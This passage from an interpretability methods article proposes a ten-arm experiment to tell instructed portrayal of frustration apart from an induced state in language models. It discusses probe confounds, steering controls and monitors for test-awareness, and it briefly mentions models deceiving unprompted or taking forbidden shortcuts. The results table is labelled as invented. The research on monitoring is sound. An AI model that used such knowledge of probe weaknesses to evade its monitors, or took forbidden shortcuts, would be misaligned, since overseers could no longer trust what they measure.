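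$$v_{\text{instruction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\mu_{\text{show},E} - \mu_{\text{hide},E}\right) + \left(\mu_{\text{show},N} - \mu_{\text{hide},N}\right)\right]$$

The last contrast tests whether the effects do add up:

$$v_{\text{interaction}} = \left(\mu_{\text{show},E} - \mu_{\text{show},N}\right) - \left(\mu_{\text{hide},E} - \mu_{\text{hide},N}\right)$$

If it clearly differs from zero, the instruction changes what the event does. The researcher should then rely on $v_{\text{event}}$, because the average over instructions mixes different effects.

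Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, shows how much a crossed design can change our interpretation of a direction. When a model is asked afterwards whether an answer is right, its judgement usually matches the answer's actual correctness, so a direction built by subtracting wrong answers it rejected from right answers it endorsed is exactly the sum of a correctness effect and a self-judgement effect. Lu collected the cases where judgement and correctness disagree. After the early layers, the combined direction usually scored endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones. In all four models, the self-judgement direction also transferred between mathematics and film questions, while the correctness direction did not.

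Lu had to sort answers after the models produced them, so endorsed and rejected answers could differ in ways other than endorsement. The proposed design is stronger in this respect because the researcher assigns both the instruction and the event.

### Adding the laboratory controls

Four more arms address explanations that the six conditions don't rule out. The placebo arm resembles the condition that pairs a neutral event with an instruction to show frustration, but it asks the model to enter that state instead of showing it. The simulator arm describes the event without naming an emotion, because hypnosis simulators had to work out for themselves how a hypnotised person would behave. The pre-inquiry arm runs on a separate copy of the model. The last arm presents the exchange as a log of another assistant's work, much as Berg and Kaiser had Maya visit the zones.

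| Arm | Human precedent | Example for frustration | What the outcome would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, neutral event | Neutral statements or clips | The user replies "Noted. Please try again." | Nothing by itself. This is the baseline. |
| No instruction, eliciting event | Film clip with no mood named | The user rejects seven answers | A change from baseline rules out an explicit request as the cause. |
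| Show, neutral event | Velten's acting groups | "Sound frustrated in your answers", then neutral replies | Unchanged later choices rule out display alone as the cause of changes after the real event. |
| Show, eliciting event | Film with an instruction to enter the mood | The same instruction, then rejections | An equal effect of the instruction with both events rules out amplification of the event. |
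| Hide, neutral event | None close | "Keep frustration out of your answers", then neutral replies | A score above baseline rules out the idea that the hiding instruction has no effect of its own. |
| Hide, eliciting event | Counter-demand instruction, roughly | The same instruction, then rejections | Changed choices with no visible frustration rule out frustrated wording as the cause. |
| Placebo | Finegan and Seligman's neutral statements | "Let this exchange make you frustrated", then neutral replies | No change rules out the request to feel frustrated as sufficient. |
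| Simulator | Orne's faked hypnosis | "Act as if the user had just rejected seven of your answers" | A difference from the real event rules out the model's ordinary imitation as the full explanation. |
| Pre-inquiry | Orne's "non-experiment" | The model reads a description of the exchange and predicts its later answers and choices | A wrong prediction rules out the expectations that the model can state. |
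| Another assistant's log | None close | The model reads the rejections as a record of someone else's work | A smaller change rules out the content of the event as the full explanation. |

Simulators may overact, so a difference between the simulator arm and the real event is more convincing when it involves something the request to simulate is unlikely to affect.

If the simulator or pre-inquiry arm reproduces the result, the event may still have had a real effect, but the researcher needs a different measure to show it.

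### Why projection can make a direction worse

A researcher who already has an instructed direction might try to remove it from the event direction by projection, which takes away everything in one direction that points along the other. In the three-axis example, whose axes are the state, the instruction's content and the event's content, the instructed direction was $a = (1, 1, 0)$ and the event direction was $b = (1, 0, 1)$. Projecting the first out of the second gives

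$$b - \frac{b \cdot a}{\|a\|^2}\,a = (1, 0, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 0) = (0.5, -0.5, 1)$$

The projection halves the state component of the event direction. The event direction contained no instruction content, so the projection had nothing useful to remove and instead introduced a negative instruction component. The cosine with the state falls from 0.71 to 0.41. As a probe, the new direction would score a model that is only processing the event twice as high as one that is only in the state.

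The projection does this because it removes what the two directions share, and here they share the state. It would be harmless only if the instructed direction contained no state, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used the same formula to study models in which steering towards one behaviour also produced another. The researchers projected the direction for the second behaviour out of the direction for the first. Steering with the result still produced both behaviours, the second in up to 80% of cases for one of the models. The toy example shows one way this can happen, since (0.5, −0.5, 1) is at right angles to the instructed direction but still contains some of the state.

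Projection can also remove a useful part of the direction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) took directions averaged over a model's answers and projected out a component linked to carrying out the task. In Gemma 2 9B, this cut steering success from 0.281 to 0.208.

### What averaging over events can and cannot remove

Averaging over different events is safer because it does not require knowing the unwanted direction in advance. Suppose that nine events each produce the same state, plus content of their own that is unrelated to the content of the others. For frustration, these could include a rejected puzzle, a tool that keeps crashing, a client who reverses every decision and a form that deletes its entries. Each event direction has a state component of 1 and a content component of 1, with the nine content components all at right angles. In the average, the state component is still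 1. The content has a length of $\sqrt{9}/9 = 1/3$, so

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/9}} \approx 0.95$$

One event gives a cosine of 0.71 and four give 0.89, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Averaging cannot remove anything else that all the events share. If half of each event's content, measured by squared length, is common to all nine, the cosine is 0.80. More events cannot raise it above $1/\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.82$.

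Besides frustration, frustrating events share a blocked goal, repeated failed attempts, and often a dissatisfied person. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* suggests that models may represent features such as how severe a constraint is and whether an action is reversible, and that emotion vectors partly pick these up. A researcher can control for a suspected feature by adding it to the neutral events. For example, the user in a neutral event could say at the start that a puzzle may have no solution and that a failed attempt is just as useful. The goal is still blocked, but there is less reason for frustration. Such controls only cover features that someone has thought of, so unsuspected ones would remain.

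Another way to separate the event from the state is to give the same rejections to a model before and after it is fine-tuned to be calmer. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 280 pairs of frustrated and calm answers, which reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. If a direction responds equally in both versions but rejections no longer change the calm version's later choices, the direction probably represents the event. A direction for the state should respond less in the calm version, since Soligo and colleagues report that the fine-tuning also reduced internal signs of negative emotion. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning can change activations for other reasons.

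### Measures that the prompt does not suggest

A model told to sound frustrated will do so, so its tone alone can't distinguish portrayal from an induced state. The useful measures are ones where the instruction to portray frustration gives no guidance on how to respond, or where nothing in the context calls for the portrayal to continue.

Orne illustrates this with an experiment on what hypnotised people do when the hypnotist leaves. The experimenter staged a power failure and hurried out of the room. Five of six hypnotised subjects took some time to come out of hypnosis. Five of six simulators kept pretending to be hypnotised for the full half hour. They had realised that the failure was staged, because some lights had stayed on and a recording machine was still running. In a second version, everything went off and the observers were better hidden. Five of six simulators then stopped pretending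 as soon as the experimenter left, while the hypnotised subjects behaved much as before. The difference between the groups was now informative, because the simulators' behaviour showed that people believed nobody was watching.

For a model, the equivalent is a later task that seems unrelated to the experiment. After the puzzles, the user could ask for help with a solvable programming problem. The researcher records whether the model gives up, takes a forbidden shortcut or checks its work. If behavior returns to normal on this task in the simulator arm but not in the event arm, imitation is a poor explanation for the event arm's behavior.

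Four kinds of measure are worth including:

- *Later choices*, such as whether to continue with the same user or move to another task. The researcher should ask both which option the model would continue with and which it would avoid, as Berg and Kaiser did.
- *Persistence* through several intervening tasks. In the show and hide conditions, the researcher should also delete the instruction and have the model process the remaining text again. Any effect that survives comes from what the model wrote or did, and not from the instruction itself.
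- *Unrelated tasks*, where frustration could plausibly affect effort or caution but the prompt does not mention either.
- *Neighbouring traits*, such as anger, sadness and low confidence. Events that produce sadness, such as bad news, should move the frustration direction less than frustrating events do. Otherwise it may represent only that something is going badly.

The questions should not mention feelings. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) points out that asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, and so may prompt it to play a character with feelings.

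### Judging, reading and counting

The judge should see only the model's answer, without the instruction, the event or the name of the arm. The user's messages should follow a fixed script, so that whoever plays the user cannot treat the arms differently. Every answer should stay in the analysis, even if it doesn't show the requested trait, because discarding those answers would restore the link between instruction and display that the design is meant to break. A second judge is a useful check. Soligo and colleagues had another model rescore 260 responses, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of the original ratings. However, two judges can agree because both respond to the same frustrated words.

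**Token position.** Zhong and Li read their persona vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This excludes the words of the answer, but it may miss a condition that develops while the model is writing, as seems to happen with uninstructed deception. A researcher could also insert the same sentence in every arm, such as "I'll look at the next task now," and take a second reading after it, so that the most recent words are identical across arms. An average over the whole answer is better used only for comparison with earlier work.

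**Neutral components.** Sofroniew and colleagues and Berg and Kaiser removed the main components of neutral text. This step is also a projection, so it can remove part of the state, and the researcher should report results with and without it. It will not remove the content of the event, because neutral text contains no repeated rejections.

**Comparison directions.** Steering experiments need random directions of the same length, and directions extracted after shuffling the labels, as controls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that real persona vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of such controls. But for sycophancy, the control directions lowered the ratings in 8 of 10 cases, so zero is not always the right baseline. Steering can also impair a model's understanding of the task. To check for this, Berg and Kaiser asked models to repeat an earlier passage word for word, and most models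 still could under strong steering.

Detection needs the same comparison. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In a reanalysis of published results, directions built from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the original scores. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts, without activations, separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Such a classifier would separate a rejected puzzle from an acknowledged one equally well. A high AUROC for the event against its neutral version is therefore necessary, but it provides little evidence about the state.

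**Independent units.** Noël also shows why a large number of answers can be misleading. He combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and wrapped identical tasks in each combination. Directions built from different halves of the tasks in the same combination had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had an average cosine of 0.3749. Reading the last token instead of averaging over the prompt hardly changed these results. A single task recovered a combination's direction almost perfectly, so adding tasks gave a very precise measurement of one particular wording.

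The units to count are therefore instruction wordings and events. Noël estimates that comparing models fairly takes about nine wordings under favourable assumptions and far more under others. Extraction is a different problem, but the estimate is still a reason to use more than one or two wordings.

Suppose each of nine events is run 100 times with the rejections and 100 times without them, and the rejections raise the rate of giving up on the later task from 10% to 30%. Treating the 900 runs per condition as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 24 points for the increase. But if the increase varies between events with a standard deviation of 12 points, its standard error is $12/\sqrt{9} = 4$ points. The interval is then 11 to 29 points, and more runs of the same nine events would hardly narrow it.

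With ten arms, nine events per arm and 50 runs per event, the experiment requires 4,500 conversations. This is feasible, since Soligo and colleagues collected 4,000 responses for each model they tested.

### Criteria for calling a direction state-like

Any candidate direction can go through the same tests, including one from ordinary opposed prompts. It deserves to be called state-like, in the functional sense, if it meets five conditions:

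1. It separates the eliciting event from the neutral one when there is no instruction, for events that played no part in its extraction.
2. Across the arms, its scores follow the changes in later choices more closely than the amount of frustration on display.
3. Within one arm and one event, runs with higher scores show larger changes in later choices. The prompt is the same in all of these runs, so its content cannot explain the relationship.
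4. Adding the direction to a neutral conversation produces those changes, more than random directions, shuffled-label directions and directions for neighbouring traits do.
5. The changes appear in more than one unrelated task and outlast at least one intervening task.

The second condition does not require performances to score low. If portrayal and state share a representation, an instruction to show frustration may also change later choices, and a good direction should then respond to that instruction.

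Tests where compliance and the trait predict opposite results are especially useful. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* includes one. If its preference vector only increased compliance with a persona prompt, steering an evil persona should have pushed it towards the harmful task regardless of which task the researchers applied the vector to. Instead, the persona's choice depended on which task they steered. Here, the equivalent tests are the conditions where the model is instructed to hide frustration after rejections or to show it after neutral replies.

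A direction that meets only the first condition is an event detector. One that follows the display but not the choices represents portrayal. The researcher should set the thresholds before looking at the test results, since there are many layers, positions and measures to choose from.

### An example with invented results

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher compares two directions. The instructed direction is extracted from prompts that tell the model to show or hide frustration. The event direction is averaged over several kinds of event and tested on other kinds. Scores are in standard deviations above the baseline. The last column is the share of runs in which the model gives up on a later, solvable programming problem.

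| Arm | Displayed frustration (0–10) | Instructed direction | Event direction | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, neutral | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10% |
| No instruction, eliciting | 4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 30% |
| Show, neutral | 7 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Show, eliciting | 8 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Hide, neutral | 1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Hide, eliciting | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 28% |
| Placebo | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 11% |
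| Simulator | 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Another assistant's log | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 15% |

In the pre-inquiry arm, the model predicts that its answers would sound frustrated, but that it would give up only 12% of the time.

The behaviour comes first, because without a change in behaviour there is no state to detect. Averaged over the three instructions, the event raises giving up by 20 points:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(30 - 10) + (33 - 12) + (28 - 10)\right] \approx 20$$

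A model told to show its frustration gives up only 3.5 points more often than one told to hide it. The rate stays close to the baseline in the placebo and simulator arms, and the model did not predict the change. Compliance with a request, imitation and frustrated wording do not explain this pattern well.

For the instructed direction, the same calculation on the scores gives an event effect of 0.8 and an instruction effect of 2.9. For the event direction, it gives an event effect of 1.9 and an instruction effect of 0.4. The instructed direction follows what the model displays, while the event direction mostly follows what the model later does.

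The choice of direction matters for monitoring. If the scores in each arm are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an unprompted, frustrated model has only an 11% chance of scoring higher on the instructed direction than a model performing frustration. The chance is 87% on the event direction.

Reading the log of another assistant's work produces 55% of the full rise in score on the event direction (1.1 out of 2.0) but only 25% of the full rise in giving up (5 points out of 20). Some of the event direction therefore represents the rejections themselves.

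Suppose that steering neutral conversations with the event direction then raises the rate of giving up from 10% to 24%. The instructed direction raises it to 15%, a sadness direction to 17%, and the strongest of 20 random directions to 12%. Within the eliciting arm, the event direction's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with giving up, and the model also checks its work less often. Half of the increase in giving up remains after three other tasks.

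The researcher would conclude that the event direction is state-like for frustration in this model, though the content of the events contaminates it somewhat. The instructed direction contains part of the same state, since it responds slightly to rejections even without an instruction, but it mainly represents portrayal and would be a poor monitor. The conclusion about the event direction would change if the log had raised its score to 2.0 without changing the later choices. If the simulators had given up 30% of the time, the researcher could not use giving up to distinguish imitation from a state and would need another measure.

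### Objections to the design

A model reads events as text, just as it reads instructions, so seven rejections may also lead it to infer that the story calls for a frustrated assistant. *Do bots feel bad?* makes the general point that a model can start to role-play without an explicit request, so removing the instruction does not guarantee removing all portrayal.

The researcher can at least vary how easily the model can infer what is expected. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) did this for classic psychology experiments. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented the same task as routine work. The paper paired each version with both the textbook material and invented material of the same structure, such as strings of symbols instead of the lines in a well-known conformity experiment. For frustration, one prompt could announce a study of emotion in language models,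 and another could present the puzzles as ordinary work. The events could also range from familiar scenes to arbitrary penalties in an invented game. An effect that appears only with the announcement or the familiar scenes would point to the model inferring what is expected. An effect that is equally strong in the disguised and unfamiliar version would be harder to explain that way, though the model could still have guessed.

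No design can eliminate this objection, because everything that happens to a language model in a conversation reaches it as text. But an expectation the model infers can produce a state in the functional sense, just as an instruction can. The design can exclude an expectation that changes only the requested words.

An instruction to hide a trait may also activate it. "Keep frustration out of your answers" contains the word "frustration", and models seem to have separate representations for emotions that a speaker conceals. The hide condition with a neutral event measures this effect, and subtracting it from the hide condition with rejections removes the part that is the same in both. The subtraction doesn't remove activity that comes from concealing a reaction that occurs only after the rejections, so researchers should give the most weight to the comparison without an instruction. They can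 also prevent display without mentioning the trait, for example by asking for only code.

Some instructions that appear to hide frustration may instead reduce it. Soligo and colleagues added reassuring messages to the puzzles, for example that finding a solution and proving there is none "are both wins". These lowered average frustration from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. Reassurance changes what the event means, so it belongs with the neutral events rather than the hiding instructions.

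Finally, the distinction between portrayal and state may not matter to someone who only wants to control a model's style. If the aim is a chatbot that sounds less frustrated, an instructed direction that changes its wording is enough, and ten arms would be a waste of effort. There may be no single right direction to find in that case. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared directions from a difference of means with directions from PCA for five traits. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the resulting texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on a classifier's score. (Two directions that both had little effect would also give similar scores, so this does not prove that both worked.)

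The distinction between instructed portrayal and induced state matters once a researcher uses the direction to make claims beyond style, such as that a monitor will detect frustration that nobody asked the model to express, or that training has removed the trait and not just its expression. A developer who steers a coding assistant until it sounds calm should still measure how often it abandons difficult tasks.
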